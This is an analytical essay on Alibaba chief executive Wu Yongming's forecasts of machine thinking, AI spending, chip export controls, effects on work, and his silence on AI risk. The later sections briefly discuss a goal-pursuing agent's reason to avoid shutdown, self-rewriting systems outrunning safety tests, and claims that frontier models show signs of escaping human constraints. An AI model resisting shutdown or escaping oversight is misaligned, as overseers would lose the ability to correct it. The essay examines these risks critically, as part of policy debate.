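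Wu forecasts far greater growth in machine thinking. At the 2026 conference he said machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as humans and would eventually do 1,000 times as much as humans do, or 99.9% of the total. That is growth of about 33,000 times, or 15 doublings. Yicai Global, unlike the Chinese reports, says machines account for less than 3% of *total* thinking, and that this share could grow by tens of thousands of times. The amount of thinking could grow that much, but the share couldn't, since going from 3% to 100% is only a 33-fold increase. Under either wording, the amount would have to grow by roughly the same factor to reach Wu's forecast.

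Wu gave no date. Machine thinking would have to double 15 times to get there, which would take about three or four years if it doubled every two to three months, as he said token use was doing in 2025. If it grew only as fast as Alibaba's energy plan, it would take about 45 years. Alibaba's planned growth from now to 2032 provides two of the 15 doublings, so nearly all of the rest would have to come from better chips, more efficient models and other companies' data centres.

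He also gave no method for measuring thinking. His model is the Industrial Revolution, after which machines came to do 99.9% of physical work. Physical work can be measured in joules whether an engine or a muscle does it, but thought has no comparable unit. Tokens are the obvious candidate, but a thousand tokens from a weak model may be worth less than ten from a strong one, and nobody knows how many tokens correspond to an hour of a person's thinking. The forecast usefully describes a world where machine thinking is cheap and plentiful, but it is too vague for anyone to prove wrong.

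Wu expects so much demand because he compares AI to electricity, 澎湃新闻 reported. When Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in 1882, people mostly used electricity to replace oil lamps and candles. Washing machines and air conditioners came later. Wu thinks AI programming tools are today's electric lamps, and that the products that will define this period don't exist yet. He may well be right, but those appliances took decades to spread, while an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years. A company could therefore lose money on chips it bought in 2026 even if it is right about demand in 2050.

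He had made an even larger claim in 2025, that each person might one day rely on the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the processors that run AI. A current GPU draws about a kilowatt, so supplying 100 of them to each of eight billion people would take more than 200 times the electricity the world now produces. Wu's vision would require either vastly more efficient chips or far fewer people using that much computing power.

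### The dispute over a bubble

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, gave one of the best-known warnings about overbuilding. At an investment conference in Hong Kong in March 2025, a month after the RMB 380 billion announcement, he said he saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble" in data centres. He worried about people raising money and building before they had customers, and he thought some American companies were investing ahead of demand.

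On the earnings call of 25 November 2025, Wu rejected the idea of a bubble, at least for the next three years. He said Alibaba couldn't install servers as fast as customers' orders grew, and that across the industry even GPUs three to five years old were running at full capacity. He added that RMB 380 billion might be too little. Wu's argument doesn't flatly contradict Tsai's, since Tsai objected to building without customers.

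The remark about old GPUs addressed a specific doubt among investors. That same month, Michael Burry, an American investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming AI chips would last longer than they will. If five-year-old chips are still heavily used, the companies' assumption looks more reasonable, but those chips may still rent for much less than they did when new. In China, export controls also keep out many of the best new chips, which makes old ones more valuable than they would be in an open market.

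In August 2026, Wu told analysts that spending on AI computing power would pay for itself within three years, and perhaps eventually in two, as profit margins rose. 界面's *阿里吴泳铭：AI算力Capex投资回报确定性非常高，Capex投入三年内回本* (2026) reports the claim. As a rough check, Alibaba spent about RMB 120 billion on AI and cloud in the year to September 2025. A year later, cloud revenue was about RMB 21 billion a quarter higher, or RMB 84 billion at an annual rate. To recover RMB 120 billion in three years, Alibaba would have to keep just under half of that extra revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. This is possible, but the calculation favors Wu's claim because part of the increase must have come from servers bought after September 2025.

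Other figures published since the 2025 call mostly support Wu on demand. Cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 64% in the latest quarter, and Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026) notes that customers had increased their advance payments for cloud services, which Tsai would presumably want to see. Wu said that AI computing power was still scarce worldwide and especially in China, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求 国内近两年尤其紧缺* (2026). But some of the demand comes from AI developers, who often pay with investors' money, and it could vanish if there is a bubble and it bursts. Alibaba says demand from carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies is also growing quickly, which is a better sign.

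Alibaba's finances are less encouraging for shareholders. The company sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August 2026 to pay for AI. Its net profit for the September quarter roughly tripled from a year earlier, but largely because its investments in other companies had gained value. Excluding such items, profit was RMB 19.9 billion, below the RMB 26.6 billion that analysts had expected. Wu expects the heaviest spending to last until mid-2028 and cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of that year. The evidence so far suggests that Alibaba has customers for what it is building, but it won't be clear whether they will pay enough until supply catches up with demand and providers have to compete on price.

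### Chips

Supply may not catch up soon. On 16 November 2026, three days before Alibaba's results, the US Commerce Department expanded its export controls. Companies now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and large data centres need one to offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba had announced new data centres in two of those countries, Malaysia and Brazil, in September 2025.

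Wu responded by lowering his near-term expectations. He said cloud revenue might grow by 30% to 45% in 2027, with growth returning to 50% or more by 2028. According to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, the 20-gigawatt target, then less than two months old, might have to come down, along with capital expenditure. He kept the goal of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. Total cloud revenue is already about $36 billion a year and would need to grow by only around 30% a year to reach $100 billion in about four years, though the target is somewhat harder because it excludes sales to Alibaba's own businesses.

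His plan now depends on T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer. T-Head's next AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, should reach the market in the first quarter of 2027. Wu calls it the most powerful AI chip developed in China, and Alibaba says it has three times the performance of the M890 and that a single cluster can hold 500,000 V900s. Supply may be a bigger problem than design. By May 2026, T-Head had shipped about 560,000 Zhenwu chips in total, only slightly more than one full-size V900 cluster would need. Wu expects production to increase substantially in 2027 or 2028.

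He also said T-Head's current chips can support training very large models, but that it was too early to know how the new rules would affect Qwen. Martin Lau, president of Tencent, which has its own cloud and models, said more bluntly that Tencent's next model would take longer to train and that the controls set back "everyone" in China.

Qwen's researchers were short of computing power well before these rules. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, said American laboratories such as OpenAI were using huge amounts of computing power for research on next-generation models, while his team used most of what it had to meet existing commitments. He thought there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

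Giving models away partly gets around Alibaba's shortage of chips. A developer in Europe or America can run Qwen on the newest Nvidia chips, which Alibaba can't freely buy, so the model can spread faster than Alibaba's own data centres. But the cloud company that owns those chips gets paid for the computing.

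## What Wu says, and does not say, about risk

Near the end of his 2025 keynote, Wu asked how people would live alongside an intelligence greater than their own. According to Geopolitechs' transcript, he answered, "We are optimistic about the future", then talked about productivity. He said a programmer can already give one instruction and have a working system by morning. He expected other work to change in the same way, so that ten hours might yield ten or a hundred times as much as before. He did not mention loss of control, misuse or regulation anywhere in the speech.

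### The record

Two of Wu's remarks in that keynote relate indirectly to risk. He said that sending every request to a distant model "does not adequately address privacy", which he treated as a technical fault that models on people's own devices would fix. He also said future models would "correct biases" as they learned. The models would be correcting themselves, and by "biases" he probably meant errors in general.

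In the second stage of Wu's roadmap, AI works towards "human-defined goals", but he doesn't say who defines the goals in the third. He does say that humanity will then press the "accelerator", and he doesn't mention any way to slow down. This may be an oversight, but the question of who sets the goals is hardest at that stage.

Yicai Global reported that Wu closed his 2026 keynote with the line "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become". According to 李, he also said AI must learn to understand sounds, images, expressions and movements as a person does, and to align with human culture, aesthetics and values. 锌产业 credits a similar remark, that a clever brain is not enough, to Liu Dayiheng of the Qwen team, so it's uncertain how much of this is Wu's own. Neither Yicai Global nor 李 reports any comment from Wu on loss of control, misuse or regulation.

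The remark about values came up in connection with models for speech, pictures and music, whose output has to reflect what people find natural or beautiful. It sounds like what AI researchers call alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims people want it to pursue. However, understanding someone's values is different from sharing them, and a swindler can understand his victims' values very well.

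At Wuzhen in November 2025, Wu asked the industry to attend to vulnerable groups, such as elderly and disabled people. This request is about who benefits from AI and does not address whether anyone will control it.

Wu was blunter about jobs with investors than in the keynote. In February 2025, he told investors that AGI might "even replace" paid human work. In the keynote seven months later, he described it as a way to free people to create and explore. Both could be true, but only for people who still have an income after their wages are gone, and he didn't say where that income would come from.

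### Electricity and the future of work

Wu's comparisons imply a fairly strong argument that superintelligence will be safe, though he never states it. Muscles once did most of the world's physical work. By his count, machines now do 99.9% of it, yet people still control the machines and still have things to do. They also became much richer, and new products created jobs that nobody had foreseen. If machines far stronger than people didn't take control, machines that think far better may not either. In his 2025 keynote, Wu said electricity had multiplied people's physical power and superintelligence would do the same for their minds. He added that every such revolution had created "entirely new demands".

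Anyone who wants to delay capable AI also has to consider the patients who would have benefited from it. Human experts are few and take years to train, and research on rare diseases has long lacked them because the returns are uncertain. 锌产业's account of the 2026 speech suggests that large numbers of agents could keep testing possible approaches in such fields.

The comparison works less well for jobs. Many people whom machines replaced in fields and workshops, or their children, moved into work that required more thinking. Wu expects machines to do 99.9% of that work too. New demand creates human jobs only where people do the work better or more cheaply than machines, or where customers want a person, as many will in nursing or teaching. Other jobs could survive if computing power is scarce, since nobody would waste expensive computing power on a task that a person can do adequately. But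 Wu looks forward to a "virtually unlimited" supply of machine intelligence, which would remove that protection.

Others at Alibaba have also made the optimistic case. Wen Jia, the group's president of public affairs, told a women's forum at the 2026 Apsara Conference that every advance in productivity had released women's abilities. Wen said the spinning jenny let women leave the home as independent workers and the washing machine saved them dozens of hours a week. The jenny is an awkward example because hand spinning had been one of the most common paid jobs for women in Britain, and machines eliminated most of that work within a few decades.

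The forum also released a survey in which the share of women currently starting a business rose from 8.4% to 17.3% in a year (庄, 2026, *AI能生成什么”转向“AI能交付什么*). That could mean AI has made it easier to start a company, or that salaried jobs have become harder to find.

Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab, said in September 2026 that AI will not, cannot and should not replace people. He compared it to the telescope, which let people see further than the naked eye and ended up as a tool for them to use. Wang was more willing than Wu to say that technology does harm. He said he felt guilty that carbon emissions had climbed during the decades of fastest technical progress, and that the power to use natural resources had blinded people to the consequences. His telescope analogy has the same weakness as Wu's power station analogy, because a telescope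 doesn't choose where to point.

Meng Fansheng, who manages Alibaba Cloud's products for schools and research, proposed a more practical rule at a conference in November 2026. AI would do repetitive work, such as sorting material and writing first drafts, while people would judge evidence, assign responsibility and define problems. This division is sensible for a university today, but it is hard to reconcile with Wu's roadmap, because Alibaba's self-improvement experiment with Qwen gave the model much of the judging and defining that Meng would leave to people.

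People who hand over their thinking to machines also risk getting worse at it. China's premier, Li Qiang, told the Wuzhen conference on 3 November 2026 that machines were becoming more like people while people were becoming more like machines. In a commentary on the speech, Liu Xiaoqing of the Zhejiang Daily urged readers not to outsource all their puzzling and hesitation. Losing strength to engines did little damage to people's ability to supervise them, but losing the habit of hard thinking would make it harder to check a machine that thinks.

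### Control over a system that changes itself

The main objection to Wu's optimism is that a system that rewrites itself, unlike a power station, doesn't stay the way its engineers built it. Engineers understand a power station's design, and an inspection remains valid until something wears out. People may not understand a design that an AI system made, and a safety test of one version may reveal little about the next. Unlike a power station, an agent that pursues a goal also has a reason to avoid a shutdown, even if it isn't hostile or conscious, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

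Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a version of this argument while sharing most of Wu's hopes. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) calls the technology one of the best ways for humanity to advance. But he thinks AI may soon be smart enough to develop its own successor, and that continued success makes it more likely that the tool becomes independent. He says that believing there is no risk in building it would be "an act of hubris or insanity". Wu has never said there is no risk, but he has told his audiences only about the hopes he shares with Clark.

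In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise two assumptions behind that half. They object to treating advanced AI as an instrument, because they think its dangers differ fundamentally from those of ordinary tools, and to treating superintelligence as merely the last step on a continuous path from today's systems. They don't discuss Wu, but he makes the first assumption in his comparison with electricity and comes close to the second in his three stages.

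Yang and colleagues' remedy is less convincing than their criticism. They propose contracts between people and machines, with software that detects conflicts, suspends them and passes them to humans for a decision. They admit that a state that makes an agreement out of necessity may abandon it once strong enough. They hope a more positive kind of contract will avoid this, but a superintelligence would be an extreme case of a party that no longer needs the agreement.

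Wu could reply in several ways, including by pointing to his own data centres. A model that needs thousands of chips depends on whoever runs them, and the operator can cut the power. This is a safeguard for now, but it would weaken as the economy came to depend on the model, just as no government can switch off the electricity grid for a week to investigate a fault.

Wu could also doubt that self-improvement will bring any sudden break. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes roughly this view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that people should treat AI as a "normal technology" unless there is a discontinuity, and says he isn't losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. If Narayanan is right, people will have time to find and fix faults, as they did with boilers and aircraft. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but Wu can't use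 it without giving up part of his own forecast. He told his 2025 audience that progress after the singularity would exceed "our imagination", which is the kind of discontinuity Narayanan makes an exception for.

### Calls to ban or slow the work

On 22 October, four weeks after the 2025 keynote, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. More than 130,000 people had signed by February 2026, according to Yang and colleagues. The ban would cover the goal Wu had just announced. Wu said at Wuzhen that superintelligence was still far off, which may make a ban seem premature. But by September 2026 he was describing a route to it, and Alibaba was reporting progress along that route.

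He gave that year's keynote while American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for a slowdown. AP's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026) pointed out that these leaders were also warning that China's AI development threatened the United States. A Chinese executive could reasonably distrust a slowdown proposed on those terms, especially while American export controls limit the chips he can buy. That distrust is a good argument for rules that bind both countries, but it doesn't show that the work is safe.

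In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testers and government power to block dangerous training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The Qwen experiment shows where such a rule would be difficult to apply. None of its 33 rounds produced a *much* stronger model, so Amodei's rule would not require a 60-day wait after each one. Waiting that long each time would have stretched the month-long run to more than five years. But many small improvements can add up to a large one, so regulators would have to measure the total improvement since the last full safety test. Wu could accept such a rule without abandoning superintelligence, and it would delay him mainly when the method worked well.

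In the same month, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay isn't a regulation, and Beijing still wants companies to spread AI through the economy, but it means Wu can't dismiss the worry as an American one.

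### What Alibaba does

Alibaba has done more about safety than Wu's speeches suggest. It set up a technology ethics committee in 2022. In December 2024 it joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing a set of AI safety commitments, which include testing models by trying to make them misbehave. It did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, although Zhipu, another Chinese developer, did. The Seoul commitments are stricter about the danger discussed here, because each company promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable and to stop developing a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

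In the same week as Wu's 2025 keynote, the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a group of models that classify requests and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. One version checks an answer as another model writes it, so a service can stop a harmful reply partway through. The team's published test results measure how well the models recognise harmful text, but don't show whether a Qwen model would deceive its operators.

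A year later Li Feifei, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer (not the Stanford professor known as Fei-Fei Li), said that businesses needed agents with security, control, trust and identity checks built in, according to 锌产业. Those features let a company limit which files an agent can open and check afterwards what it did. They would also help contain a misbehaving agent if it couldn't bypass them.

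The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. This was the lowest overall grade of the eight companies it covered, and the highest was a C+. One important reason for Alibaba's grade was that it had not published a safety framework, a document saying which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it can underrate one that tests in private, and the institute campaigns against superintelligence. Still, anyone can verify that the framework is missing, and Alibaba could publish one without slowing its research much.

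Giving models away makes safeguards harder to maintain. When Alibaba runs Qwen on its own cloud, it can filter requests, ban an abusive customer and replace a faulty version. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out Qwen3Guard and retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Alibaba can't recall the copies. By September 2026, people had downloaded its open models more than three billion times, according to 李.

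Few people own the hardware to run Qwen3.8-Max, so its size offers some protection against misuse, but the smaller models lack that protection. Qwen3.8-27B, which that month became the most popular open model in the history of the sharing site Hugging Face, fits on a good home computer because its weights need only about 14 gigabytes of memory when compressed to four bits each.

Openness also has safety benefits, because independent researchers can examine and test an open model's internals without asking permission and may find faults that Alibaba missed. For a model too weak to do great harm, these benefits probably outweigh the risks. That balance worsens as models approach the abilities Wu hopes for, because a release can't be undone and a dangerous ability may be discovered only afterwards. A waiting period like Amodei's would also be nearly impossible to enforce on a self-improving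 model that anyone could run.

### What Wu's silence shows

Wu's product keynote is a poor guide to his fears about AI, because he was speaking to developers and customers, and few companies use such an occasion to explain how their main project might go wrong. Chinese executives have further reasons to be careful. Afra recalls that Wang Xing, head of the delivery company Meituan, drew official scrutiny after posting a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as criticism of the state. Afra also notes that China has no public figure comparable to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, so Wu faced less pressure to discuss the risks than an American executive would.

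This makes his silence weak evidence that he is unconcerned. His optimism is somewhat better evidence, because he chose to raise the question of how people would coexist with superintelligence and answered it by forecasting higher output. Political caution is also a weaker excuse now that *Qiushi* has discussed human extinction. His decisions would reveal more than another speech, above all whether Alibaba would withhold the weights of a flagship model that failed a safety test.
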